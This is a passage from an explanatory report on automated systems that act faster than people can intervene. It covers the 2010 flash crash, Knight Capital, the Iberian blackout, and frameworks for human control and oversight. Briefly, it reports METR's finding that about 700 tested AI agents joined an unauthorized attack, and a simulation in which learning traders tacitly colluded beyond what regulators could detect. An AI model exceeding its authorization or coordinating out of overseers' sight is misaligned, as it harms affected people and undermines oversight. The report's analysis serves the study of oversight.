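| 5,000 | 25 MW | €35 | €45 | €10 |
| 10,000 | 50 MW | €40 | €40 | €0 |
| 15,000 | 75 MW | €45 | €35 | −€10 |

A company that tried the controller in 100 homes would correctly measure a gain of €19.80 for those homes, but it could not use that figure to predict what would happen in 10,000. Choosing the 100 homes at random would not help, because the trial still would not show what happens when everyone has the controller.

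If all 10,000 batteries switch from charging to discharging in the same second, the grid has to absorb a swing of 100 MW. Random delays of up to ten minutes would spread this out to about 10 MW a minute. The delays would do much less to limit the effect on the price, since the batteries would still buy and sell the same amounts.

### The US market crash of May 6, 2010

Three well-documented failures show how such interactions develop. All three involved mainly rule-based automation, so they are better evidence about interaction than about learning.

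On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by nearly 1,000 points and quickly recovered much of the loss, closing 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). In a joint account that September, staff of the SEC and the CFTC, which regulate US stock and futures markets, traced the crash to a fund that wanted to sell about $4.1 billion worth of E-Mini contracts (75,000 futures on the S&P 500 share index). The fund's algorithm sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

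The rule worked as though high volume meant plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, whose programs hold a position for seconds or minutes, bought some of the contracts and soon began reselling them, often to each other. If this raised volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, the fund's algorithm would sell 4,500 a minute instead of 900, even though no long-term buyers had arrived.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened | Could a person have acted? |
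|---|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's algorithm started selling | Yes, the fund's traders could slow or cancel it |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency programs sold contracts they had just bought, and the price fell about 3% | Yes, but they had only minutes |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency programs traded over 27,000 contracts but kept only about 200 | No |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, after which the price began to recover | No, the pause was too short for a considered decision |
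| 2:45–3:00 | Many firms' programs stopped trading individual shares, some of which sold for a cent and others for $100,000 | Yes, staff could check their data and restart, but this took time |
| After the close | Exchanges cancelled trades more than 60% away from earlier prices | Yes |

The best opportunity to intervene came before 2:32. The same fund had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using human traders and algorithms that took price into account.

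The fund's share of the blame is disputed. CME, which runs the futures exchange, objected that the order was a small part of the day's volume and that the fund sold more than half of the contracts while prices were recovering. The regulators' figures support the second point, since the algorithm had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. In a 2017 study of the trading records, Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on that day. US authorities said he had contributed to the crash, but some researchers doubt that his orders had much effect.

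Regardless of who started it, the regulators draw a more general conclusion. In a passage reprinted in Misunderstood Finance (2010), they warn that interactions between execution programs and trading algorithms can quickly erode liquidity (the ability to trade without moving the price much). They add that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity in a volatile market.

### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

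Knight Capital was a US broker whose rule-based router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a faulty update turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, which cost Knight over $460 million.

The router still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function relied on a counter to stop when an order was complete, but Knight moved that counter in 2005 and did not retest the function. The 2012 update was supposed to replace the old function, but it reused its activation flag. On any server without the update, that flag would start the old function, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

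- From July 27: a technician installed the update on seven of eight servers and missed the last. A second technician could have caught this, but Knight did not require a check.
- 8:01 a.m. on August 1: Knight's system began sending staff e-mails about the error, 97 of them before the market opened. Staff had almost an hour and a half to act, but nobody had designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
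- 9:30 a.m.: the market opened and the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. Senior staff saw a large position building up but could not quickly tell where it came from.
- During the next 45 minutes: staff searched for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the update from the seven correct servers, which started the old function there too. They could have disconnected the router instead, but had no procedure that told them when to do so.

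The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could stop orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in positions, counting both shares bought and shares sold short. If those positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second, too fast for any person to enforce the limit. A simple automatic check could have enforced it.

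The fault was in Knight's system, but it affected everyone trading the same shares. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Other firms' programs could not distinguish the mistaken demand from real demand.

The SEC blamed missing controls as well as the faulty installation. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

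### The Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal was the first of its kind in Europe, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. It began with voltage that was too high. Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage.

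Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that at a typical setting, a 500 MW fall in output would reduce the reactive power absorbed by about 100 MVAr. When the voltage at a plant got too high, a programmed relay disconnected the plant to protect its equipment. The plant then absorbed nothing, and the voltage at neighbouring plants rose further.

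The timeline combines the briefing with Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the 472-page final report.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened | Could a person have acted? |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power flows oscillated twice. Operators reduced exports and reconnected lines, which calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage | Yes, and they did |
| 12:22–12:32 | The grid seemed to settle | Yes, by connecting more reactors, which absorb reactive power, but the voltage was still within limits |
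| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduced output by about 500 MW, and voltage rose quickly | Hardly, because operators had to switch the reactors manually |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected 355 MW of generation | No |
| 12:33:16–12:33:18 | Plants producing another 1,655 MW disconnected | No |
| 12:33:19–12:33:24 | Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe, and their links to France and Morocco disconnected | No |

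About 42% of Spain's reactor capacity was not connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some reactors when voltage was low during the oscillations. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. Automatic reactors or plants that responded to voltage might have solved this, but a faster operator would not have.

The panel found several contributing causes. Some conventional power stations had absorbed less reactive power than required, some relays disconnected plants too early, and Spain's voltage limit was close to the level at which plants disconnect. The data are still incomplete, and Power Magazine reports that another 208 MW of small wind and solar units reduced output or disconnected for unknown reasons.

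Researchers also disagree about the role of inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in the grid's frequency. The panel's simulations showed that more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe's grid. Wang, Montanari and Motter (2026), in *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate*, accept that a voltage problem started the failure but argue that low inertia helped it spread. In their simulation, quadrupling the inertia slowed the spread to 36% of its original speed. The disturbance would then have reached the French border in about eleven seconds instead of less than four. The extra time could help automatic controls but would still be too short for a person to intervene.

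Generating companies say the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, knew about the voltage problems, while Red Eléctrica blames power stations that failed to control voltage (Nació Digital, *La CNMC obre nous expedients sancionadors a 35 empreses per l'apagada*). Spain's regulator, the CNMC, has opened dozens of cases. It says the alleged breaches do not in themselves make these companies the cause of the blackout (González, *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout*, 2026). The CNMC had calculated the first fines by December 2026 (El Español, *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón*, 2026), but the case against Red Eléctrica is due to come last (Qué!, *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico*, 2026).

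### Defences for the whole system

Exchanges and grid operators use automatic limits that apply across many participants.

| Defence | What triggers it | How it can fail or spread the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Trading halt | A share or an index falls by a set percentage | Traders may rush to sell before the halt, or sell in a market that is still open |
| Price band | An order would trade too far from the recent average price | The band moves with the average, so it may not stop a steady fall |
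| Order limit | One firm's order or total position exceeds a cap | Many firms can stay within their caps and still cause a crash together |
| Kill switch | A person or monitor detects abnormal trading by one firm | The firm is left with positions it can't sell, and if many firms stop, buyers disappear |
| Varied trip settings | Frequency or voltage passes a threshold that differs between plants | One disconnection may push the next plant past its threshold |
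| Automatic load shedding | Frequency falls below a set level | It does not correct high voltage, and may disconnect rooftop solar along with consumers |

After the 2010 crash, US regulators lowered the threshold for a market-wide halt and introduced price bands for individual shares. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 now stops trading for 15 minutes, and most large shares can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. Halts give people time to think, but they can also change what traders do beforehand. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On January 7, the market hit the second limit about two minutes after trading resumed from the first halt. Regulators dropped the system after four trading days. Many observers blamed traders who sold early because they feared a halt would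 stop them from selling, though prices might have fallen anyway.

A stopping rule that is sensible for one firm can be harmful when many firms use it. In 2010, many firms had programmed their systems to pause after a large price move, in case the data were wrong. When they paused together, the only buy orders left for some shares were at prices so low that nobody had expected to trade at them. By contrast, a kill switch would have prevented most of Knight's losses because Knight was the only firm with the fault.

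Setting systems to disconnect at different thresholds works when each disconnection reduces the problem. Germany once had so many solar inverters set to switch off at 50.2 Hz that a small rise in grid frequency could have cut off more generation than Europe's reserves could replace. The government had owners change the settings on about 315,000 systems so they would switch off at different frequencies. Excess generation raises the frequency, so the first disconnections lower it and the other plants can stay connected.

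When voltage is high, the same approach can start a chain reaction. Suppose three neighbouring plants are set to disconnect at 438, 440 and 443 kV, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 3 kV. If the voltage reaches 438 kV, the first plant disconnects and raises it to 441 kV. The second plant then disconnects and raises it to 444 kV, so the third disconnects too. If the first plant's threshold had been 440 kV, all three would have stayed connected.

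Load shedding disconnects some consumers so that demand matches the remaining supply. In Britain in August 2019, frequency fell to 48.8 Hz after several generators disconnected. Automatic load shedding cut off about a million customers and stopped the fall. Carbon Brief reports that load shedding in Spain and Portugal began as frequency fell to 48 Hz. The panel found that it worked as designed but could not stop a failure caused by high voltage. Disconnecting consumers can raise voltage, because lightly loaded lines absorb less reactive power. The panel therefore recommends defence plans that also respond to rapid voltage changes.

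### When the systems learn

Learned systems add another difficulty because each one adapts to what the others do. A trading rule that earned money last month may fail after competitors retrain theirs, even if nothing else in the market has changed.

Most of the evidence comes from simulation. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji let reinforcement-learning traders compete in a simulated market. The traders learned to trade less aggressively than competing traders normally would, which raised their profits and made prices less informative. Nobody had programmed them to cooperate, and they could not communicate, so a regulator looking for secret agreements would find none. In some conditions they learned to respond to a rival's aggressive trading by making it unprofitable. In others they shared a learning error and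 stopped trying aggressive trades after some lost money through bad luck.

Field evidence is harder to get because trading firms rarely disclose which of their rules are learned. The closest evidence comes from a study by Stephanie Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software, some of which learns from data. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both adopted the software. Its effect on one station therefore depended on the other's choice, which is interference in a real market. But the researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations used the software, and could not see how it worked.

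Research on learned grid control also relies mostly on simulation. In 2021, Jianhong Wang and colleagues published a test environment in which separate learning agents control solar inverters in different parts of a network. Researchers usually train such agents together, so each can adapt to the others. But real inverters come from different manufacturers, and one company can update its software without telling the rest.

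Field experience with programmed batteries is more encouraging. In October 2019, a coal-fired unit in Queensland failed and the Australian grid lost 748 MW. Home batteries in South Australia detected the fall in frequency and automatically supplied power. The batteries helped by all responding the same way because the grid needed more power at that moment, but the event doesn't show what would happen if learned controllers pursued different goals.

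Learned agents can also act together outside markets and grids. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 AI agents being tested had joined the same unauthorized attack.

### What joint testing can and cannot establish

Joint testing means running several systems together, in simulation or with real equipment. A simulation can show how the effect of an action changes as more systems take it. In the battery example, simulating 100, 5,000 and 10,000 homes would reveal the problem before anyone installed the controller, if the model of prices was right.

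Albustami and Taha developed a way to check whether one disconnection on a grid will cause others before slower controls can respond. They tested it on four standard network models and a simulated network of 2,000 connection points. It flagged every event that caused a second disconnection within the time the relays took to act, and never classed a plant as safe if it disconnected within that time. These results are promising, but an operator would need to know the relay settings or at least their possible range. In Spain, many settings differed from the requirements, and operators could not see most rooftop solar systems. The method can identify plants whose data are too poor to judge whether they are safe, but only if the operator knows those plants exist.

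Exercises with real staff and equipment reveal other faults, such as telephones that fail in a power cut or generators that won't start without outside power. Several attempts to restart parts of Spain's grid failed after the blackout. The panel recommends joint restoration exercises at least every three years. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports the CNMC's warning that the restoration process has never been fully tested. A full test would require blacking out the country, so operators have to test parts of the process and simulate the rest.

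Tests can also introduce faults. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend test of its recovery systems, and one of its trading desks was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

No joint test can cover every combination. Twenty systems with three operating modes each can be combined in about 3.5 billion ways, which would take about 110 years to test at one per second. Testers can concentrate on the combinations that seem most dangerous, but competitors may not share their software, and machine-learning systems may change after the test.

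A gradual rollout provides field evidence that simulation can't. A grid company could turn on the battery controllers in whole towns, chosen at random, and compare local voltage and equipment loads with those in other towns. This would capture interactions within each town but miss much of the effect on a national price, which changes for every town at once. The company would therefore also need to track that price as the number of homes grows. Even a successful rollout may not include a day when a power station fails and every battery reaches its limit at the same time.

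## How people keep control when they cannot make the decision

The company behind the home batteries cannot approve every charge, but it can set a limit beforehand on how many batteries switch at once, disconnect them if something goes wrong, and change the rule after studying the records.

### Before, during and after the action

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) work through the example of an insulin pump that adjusts its own doses. The table sorts their account by when people can act.

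| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Doctor and manufacturer | Wearer, parent or school nurse | Doctor and manufacturer |
| What they know | The patient's history and the pump's known weaknesses | The glucose trend, the insulin still active and how the patient feels | Weeks of glucose and dosing records, and reports of incidents |
| What they can change | Whether the patient uses the pump, and its settings | They can override a dose, suspend the pump or switch to manual | Settings, software and training |
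| By when | Before the patient starts using it | Before glucose falls dangerously low | Before the same fault happens again (routine reviews are quarterly) |

The wearer of an insulin pump knows the most about the present moment but has the least time to act, and may be asleep. The doctor sees weeks of records, but too late to help with last night's low glucose. Nobody can intervene while an airbag is deploying, so its designers have to foresee whatever a person might have noticed.

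*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates control, which means operational measures before or during use that prevent a failure, from oversight. Oversight means management and policy decisions, along with work after the event to detect failures, correct them or discourage new ones. A cap on the pump's dose is control, and a quarterly review is oversight. An alarm is also oversight, and it prevents harm only if someone can then use a control. Other researchers use the words differently (Gaube and colleagues count stopping a dose as oversight), but the distinction helps identify a common gap, in which a company has audits, incident reports and a review board but no way to stop the next failure.

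Control in advance needs clear limits and well-understood surroundings, which engineers have for a fuel injector but not for a city street. Correction afterwards needs an action that someone can undo. A bank can reverse a fraudulent payment if it notices soon enough, but nobody can undo a death caused by a weapon.

Reviewers also have to be able to see the error, which is hard when a forecast is self-fulfilling, as in the radiotherapy example. Manheim and Homewood give the example of predictive policing, where officers may record more crime wherever the software sends them. Using a system for a new purpose can also remove a safeguard, even if the software is unchanged. A driverless car that pulls over and waits for instructions may depend on a passenger to report the problem, but a car carrying only parcels has no passenger to do so.

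Oversight is useful even when it comes too late to help the people harmed. It gives managers a reason to prevent failures, helps engineers avoid repeating them and warns other companies. Manheim and Homewood therefore see a strong case against letting companies keep accidents secret or settle without admitting fault.

### What an intervention needs

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so appointing someone to watch is not enough. That person must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority and skill to act, and an action that works in the circumstances.

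With the insulin pump, any of the five requirements can go unmet. The phone that sounds the alarm may have a flat battery, or the wearer may sleep through the alarm. A wearer who feels shaky may trust a normal reading on the display. A school nurse may see the problem but have no permission to suspend the pump, and suspending it may not help if too much insulin is already active. If each requirement is met 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five are met only 59% of the time.

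Gaube and colleagues therefore want further layers of oversight behind the person watching in real time. Developers and senior clinicians look for patterns across many cases, and compliance staff check the system against laws and contracts. The researchers applied their template for documenting these arrangements to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical scans. In the hiring example, they found that two people shared responsibility for oversight and that each might leave a problem to the other. They did not measure whether using the template reduces harm.

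People can also prepare an intervention before they need it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* defines an intervention as a temporary change, after which the system resumes its normal behaviour. For example, a driver who sees small children near a self-parking car can pause it until they have passed, whereas an emergency stop would end the process. The driver could also steer for a while, or tell the car to turn sooner to avoid a tree's roots. The system returns to normal by itself, so nobody has to remember to switch it back.

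Some of these changes apply to a future period, so they are useful when nobody can act in the moment. A person with diabetes can set a higher glucose target before a run, and Waymo can now mark a blackout area for its cars. But if users have to do this all the time, the developers need to change the system itself.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and governments debating autonomous weapons said they wanted to preserve "meaningful human control", but they did not agree on what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the phrase a philosophical definition, based on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The process fails to respond to reasons when, for example, a phobia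 keeps someone indoors even though they see good reason to go out and help an injured neighbour. The paper treats an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and sets two conditions for keeping it under control.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If a commander wants to hit a vehicle only when no children are nearby, the weapon must hold fire whenever children are nearby, including in situations that have not happened yet. A good record doesn't prove that a system will do this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies perfectly well, but researchers found that it relied on snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

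This differs from the usual engineering idea of control, which concerns how a controller's commands make a machine move. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking depends mainly on whether the system's behaviour fits its controllers' reasons and changes with them. A driver with both hands on the wheel has little control in this sense if the car does not respond to the brake pedal. A sleeping passenger may have more if the car drives as the passenger would want and the law requires.

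The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The same person must understand both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Boeing's MCAS had a similar split, because the company relied on pilots to contain a malfunction it had not trained them to handle.

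Neither condition makes an action right. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot spare civilians and still uses it for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, and is guilty because of that control.

### Is control in advance enough?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss two opposing views. Peter Asaro argues that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it starts. Mark Roorda argues that careful planning under NATO's targeting procedures is enough, even if nobody takes part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that the controlling decision can come long before the effect, but they doubt that today's procedures are good enough.

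Deciding in advance makes tracking harder, because the facts can change before the system acts. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to destroy trucks at an empty depot, and there is a 1% chance each hour that civilians arrive. If the weapon strikes within ten minutes, the chance that civilians have arrived is about 0.2%. If it circles for a day, the chance is about 21%. Unless someone can call it back, the weapon must recognize civilians by itself or the commander must keep the mission short. Tight limits on time and area can therefore partly replace a person who could intervene.

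People can also change the surroundings so that fewer hard cases arise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that can't deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful control in a lane that cyclists never enter.

Airbags show that control in advance can work, though early designs had to be corrected. Early airbags in the United States killed some small children in minor crashes because the controller responded to deceleration regardless of who was in the seat. Many later designs sense the passenger's weight and switch the airbag off for a small child. The relevant facts are few and measurable, and engineers had years of crashes to learn them from. A learned dosing rule is harder to check, because it may be correctly optimized for a reward that leaves out something patients and doctors care about.

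Tracing is also hard to achieve. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general should know before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes how accurate the weapon is, whether it can obey the laws of war where it will be used, whether an enemy could tamper with its software and whether staff could switch it off immediately. A procedure can require a general to consider these questions, but it can't ensure that the general understands the answers.

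Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that reasons often do not settle what to do. One example is the choice between an operation that prolongs life but causes severe pain and a shorter life without pain. In such cases, even a system that tracks every relevant reason has no basis for choosing. Kozlovski examines three proposals for deciding which reasons a system should follow, including explicit moral limits on where and how a car may drive, and argues that none deals with this problem adequately.

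A doctor who has time can ask the patient what they want, but when there is no time, someone has to choose beforehand. The patient can do this in a written directive. Without one, a designer who has never met the patient makes the choice, which may be reasonable but isn't the patient's own.

Researchers have not agreed on a test for human control that a regulator could apply. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of the medical literature, found tracing in 17 of the works it covered and tracking in 12, but no consistent view of which conditions are essential.

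### Who takes the blame

Organizations sometimes keep a person in the process who has little control but takes the blame when it fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern after studying well-known accidents with automated systems and the press coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary of Elish's argument by EPIC, an organization for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

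In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Kozlovski lists those who might bear responsibility: the designers, the software engineers, the test driver, the legislators who allowed such cars on public roads, and Uber. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The test driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The case fits Elish's description only in part, because the driver could probably have braked in time if she had been watching. But Uber had assigned one person to watch a car in which she rarely had to intervene, and people do that kind of work badly.

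Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company, including managers, for the conditions that had left one controller alone at two workstations. In a fair inquiry, investigators ask the questions in the insulin table about everyone involved. If the operator had too little time to use a veto, most of the responsibility lies with whoever approved that time limit.

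In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green argues that rules requiring a person to supervise an algorithm have two flaws. First, most of the evidence suggests that people can't reliably catch an algorithm's errors and biases or make up for its inflexibility. Second, the rules create a false sense of security that makes officials more willing to adopt algorithms, and they shift accountability away from those officials and the companies that sell the algorithms.

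Green writes about government decisions, many of which leave hours or days for review, so the first flaw should be worse when a person has only seconds. Not all the evidence supports Green. In the sepsis study by Sivaraman's group, physicians often improved on poor advice when they had time to think. That finding supports giving people a real chance to review a decision, but it doesn't support naming a supervisor without checking whether that person can do the job.

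### When to let the machine act

Suppose an alarm is right 90% of the time. A missed threat costs 100 units of harm, and acting in time prevents all of it. A person who checks the alarm is always right but arrives too late in 80% of cases. If C is the cost of acting on a false alarm, the average costs per alarm are:

- Waiting for the person: 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72
- Acting at once: 0.1 × C

Acting at once is better if 0.1 × C is less than 72, that is, if C is below 720. Letting the machine act is therefore better even if a wrong action does seven times as much harm as a missed threat and the person never makes a mistake. If the person sometimes made mistakes, waiting would be worse still.

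The break-even cost depends heavily on the other figures.

| Alarm is right | Person is too late | Acting at once is better if C is below |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 1,520 |
| 90% | 80% | 720 |
| 90% | 40% | 360 |
| 80% | 80% | 320 |
| 50% | 80% | 80 |

If the 90% comes from only 100 past alarms, the true figure could plausibly be between 83% and 94%, which puts the break-even cost between about 390 and 1,250. With a C of 500, acting at once is better at 90% but worse below 86%. This uncertainty is a reason to collect more evidence first, if the threat allows, but it doesn't by itself favour waiting. If the alarm's accuracy is equally likely to be 80% or 100%, the average is 90% and the break-even cost is still 720.

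The share of alarms that are real can also change even if the alarm system stays the same. Of 100 alarms, 90 might be real and 10 false. If real threats become ten times rarer and false alarms stay as common, there are 9 real alarms for every 10 false ones, and the break-even cost falls from 720 to 72. For the same reason, Patriot's automatic mode suited heavy missile attacks better than the war in Iraq.

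Rare disasters matter even more. Suppose a wrong action usually causes a loss of 100, but one time in a hundred it causes one of 100,000, perhaps by starting a wider conflict. The average C is then 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,099, so acting at once causes an average loss of about 110 per alarm, and waiting is better. Looking only at the usual loss would give the opposite answer, and a short record of use would probably not include the disaster.

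### Holding actions that people can undo

The calculation changes again if the machine can keep the situation from getting worse until a person arrives. Suppose security software detects a probable attack on an office computer, with a 10% chance that the alarm is false. Wiping the computer would stop an attack but destroy the user's work, a loss of 1,000 if the alarm is false. Wiping it at once therefore leads to an average loss of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 from false alarms, which is worse than waiting.

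The software could instead isolate the computer from the network and leave its files alone. Suppose isolation costs 1 per hour of lost work, a person checks the computer after five hours, and one real attack in ten has already spread by the time of the alarm. The average cost is then 5 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 = 14.

| Response | Average cost per alarm |
|---|---|
| Wait for a person | 72 |
| Wipe at once | 100 |
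| Isolate, then let a person decide | 14 |

The person is no faster than before but now has time to make the permanent decision. The person can also check whether the alarm was right, because the computer was not wiped and the evidence is still there. The results of these checks gradually improve the estimate of the alarm's accuracy.

Isolating a computer works only if someone then checks it. If an alarm sounds at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody is on duty until 9 a.m. on Monday, the computer is cut off for 63 hours. The average loss rises to 63 + 9 = 72, compared with 90 for doing nothing, so most of the advantage of isolation is gone.

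The operating envelope also needs exceptions. Isolating the server that carries a hospital's drug orders, even for an hour, might do more harm than the attack unless the hospital has a tested backup. An attacker who knows the rule could set off false alarms to make a company disconnect its own computers. A cap on automatic isolations would limit that damage, but a real attack could then spread quickly to more computers than the cap allows the system to isolate.

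### Putting control into the design

Researchers and policy groups disagree about what to do when no holding action is available. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the management professor Michael Santoro argues that people should exercise control mainly when designing a system. His example is a report that links a white van to a threat in a combat zone. Most white vans are harmless, so any rule for attacking them must balance missed threats against innocent deaths. Santoro wants leaders to set that balance in advance through doctrine and law, instead of leaving it to a tired soldier. In the alarm example, they would have to state openly how large C is.

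Some people object that soldiers notice things a model can't, such as a van moving oddly for the neighbourhood. Santoro answers that if such cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into the model. Others object that every battle is new. He answers that if a situation is too strange for a model trained on many operations, one person under extreme pressure will probably fail to handle it too.

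Petrov's false alarm suggests a limit to Santoro's argument. Petrov needed only a good reason to doubt the signal and didn't have to classify it better than the computer did. The argument is strongest when the operator knows nothing that the system doesn't, which is the condition Santoro himself sets.

Santoro leaves operators the task of watching for signs that the whole system is failing and stepping in if it is. With lethal force, that may take too long. If a fault raises the share of wrongful attacks to 5%, there is a 36% chance that none of the first 20 attacks is wrongful, and several people may be dead before operators can see a pattern.

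He would extend accountability to everyone in the chain, in proportion to fault. An engineer who followed good practice would bear less responsibility than one who ignored a known failure. Santoro makes a civilian version of the argument in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?* and adds that these trade-offs are policy choices that need democratic accountability. A city can publish the priorities of its police dispatch software, but an army is unlikely to publish its targeting thresholds, so voters would have to trust officials to choose them well.

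### Keeping five seconds for a person

In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by Jacqueline Viteznik, the US policy organization Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack, so that a person has time to judge the recommendation. The rule would cover attacks on people, vehicles and ships when time is not critical. Commanders could waive it, and it would not apply to systems that shoot down incoming rockets, shells or missiles.

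The five-second figure comes mainly from studies of drivers taking over from automated cars. ARI reports that drivers with less than about three seconds cannot build even a minimal understanding of the situation, and that understanding improves until about seven seconds. It bases its upper limit on combat research in which position updates that arrived ten seconds late made identification much worse. This evidence supports having a minimum time more strongly than it supports setting that minimum at five seconds, because deciding whether a vehicle is a lawful target is a different task from steering around an obstacle, and even for drivers the recommended warnings range from 5 to 15 seconds.

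ARI also cites the Patriot shootdown of a British Tornado. It says the operator had less than ten seconds, while the British inquiry found that the operator had a minute. ARI acknowledges that its minimum would not have solved the problem.

The window could still reduce the total expected loss. In the alarm example, suppose a five-second window lets 2% of real threats succeed, which adds an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.8 per alarm. If the operator uses the time to stop the attack in one false alarm out of five, and never stops a response to a real threat, the window prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.2 × C per alarm, where C is the loss from a wrong attack. This is more than 1.8 when C is more than 90. But if the operator approves everything, the window prevents no loss. The same is likely to happen if ten recommendations arrive together, because the operator then has half a second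 for each.

Because of its exclusions, the proposal does little for decisions that are too fast for any person to make. It is aimed at officers who could have had enough time but whose procedures or equipment left them too little. ARI concedes that a delay could put US forces at a disadvantage against an enemy that doesn't wait. The waiver addresses that risk, but commanders may use it most in a major war, when the largest number of decisions would need review.

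### Not deploying the system

The third position is that nobody should use a system if nobody can intervene. Manheim and Homewood cite a 2025 argument by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues that fully autonomous general-purpose systems should never be built. They take the narrower position that a developer has to show that the planned control and oversight are enough for the particular risk, and that for some uses no existing method is enough. Other critics consider it wrong in itself for a machine to decide that a person should die, however accurate the machine is, and they think no value of C in the delegation calculation can represent that wrong.

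Applied to everything, this position would rule out airbags and implanted defibrillators, and people would die as a result. Its supporters can reply that these devices respond to an existing danger, and that physics limits the time available. A trading firm or an army that buys faster machines is partly creating the shortage of time, both for itself and for its rivals. Forgoing those machines doesn't deprive anyone of a safety device like an airbag. But a firm or an army that holds back alone may lose to one that doesn't, so restraint may need a rule that binds all of them, as a trading halt does on an exchange.

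A less absolute rule would allow a system only where its worst plausible mistake is small, reversible or very unlikely. A ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles over empty sea might pass. A weapon that searches a city for a certain type of vehicle would be much less likely to, because each additional hour of searching gives it more chances to kill the wrong people.

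## What laws and regulators require

Few laws ban a system on the grounds that nobody can intervene in time. Most allow the system to act but regulate what people do before and after. A rule can require human involvement in each decision, a way to stop the system, evidence before release, or records afterwards. The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | Person at the moment of decision | Way of stopping the system | Evidence before release | Records afterwards |
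|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Only for some biometric identification | Yes, where appropriate and proportionate | Yes | Logs, for at least six months |
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | No, if an exception applies | Review by a person on request | Impact assessment | Enough to explain the decision |
| US guidance on closed-loop medical devices | No | Fallback mode | Yes | Incident reports, under other rules |
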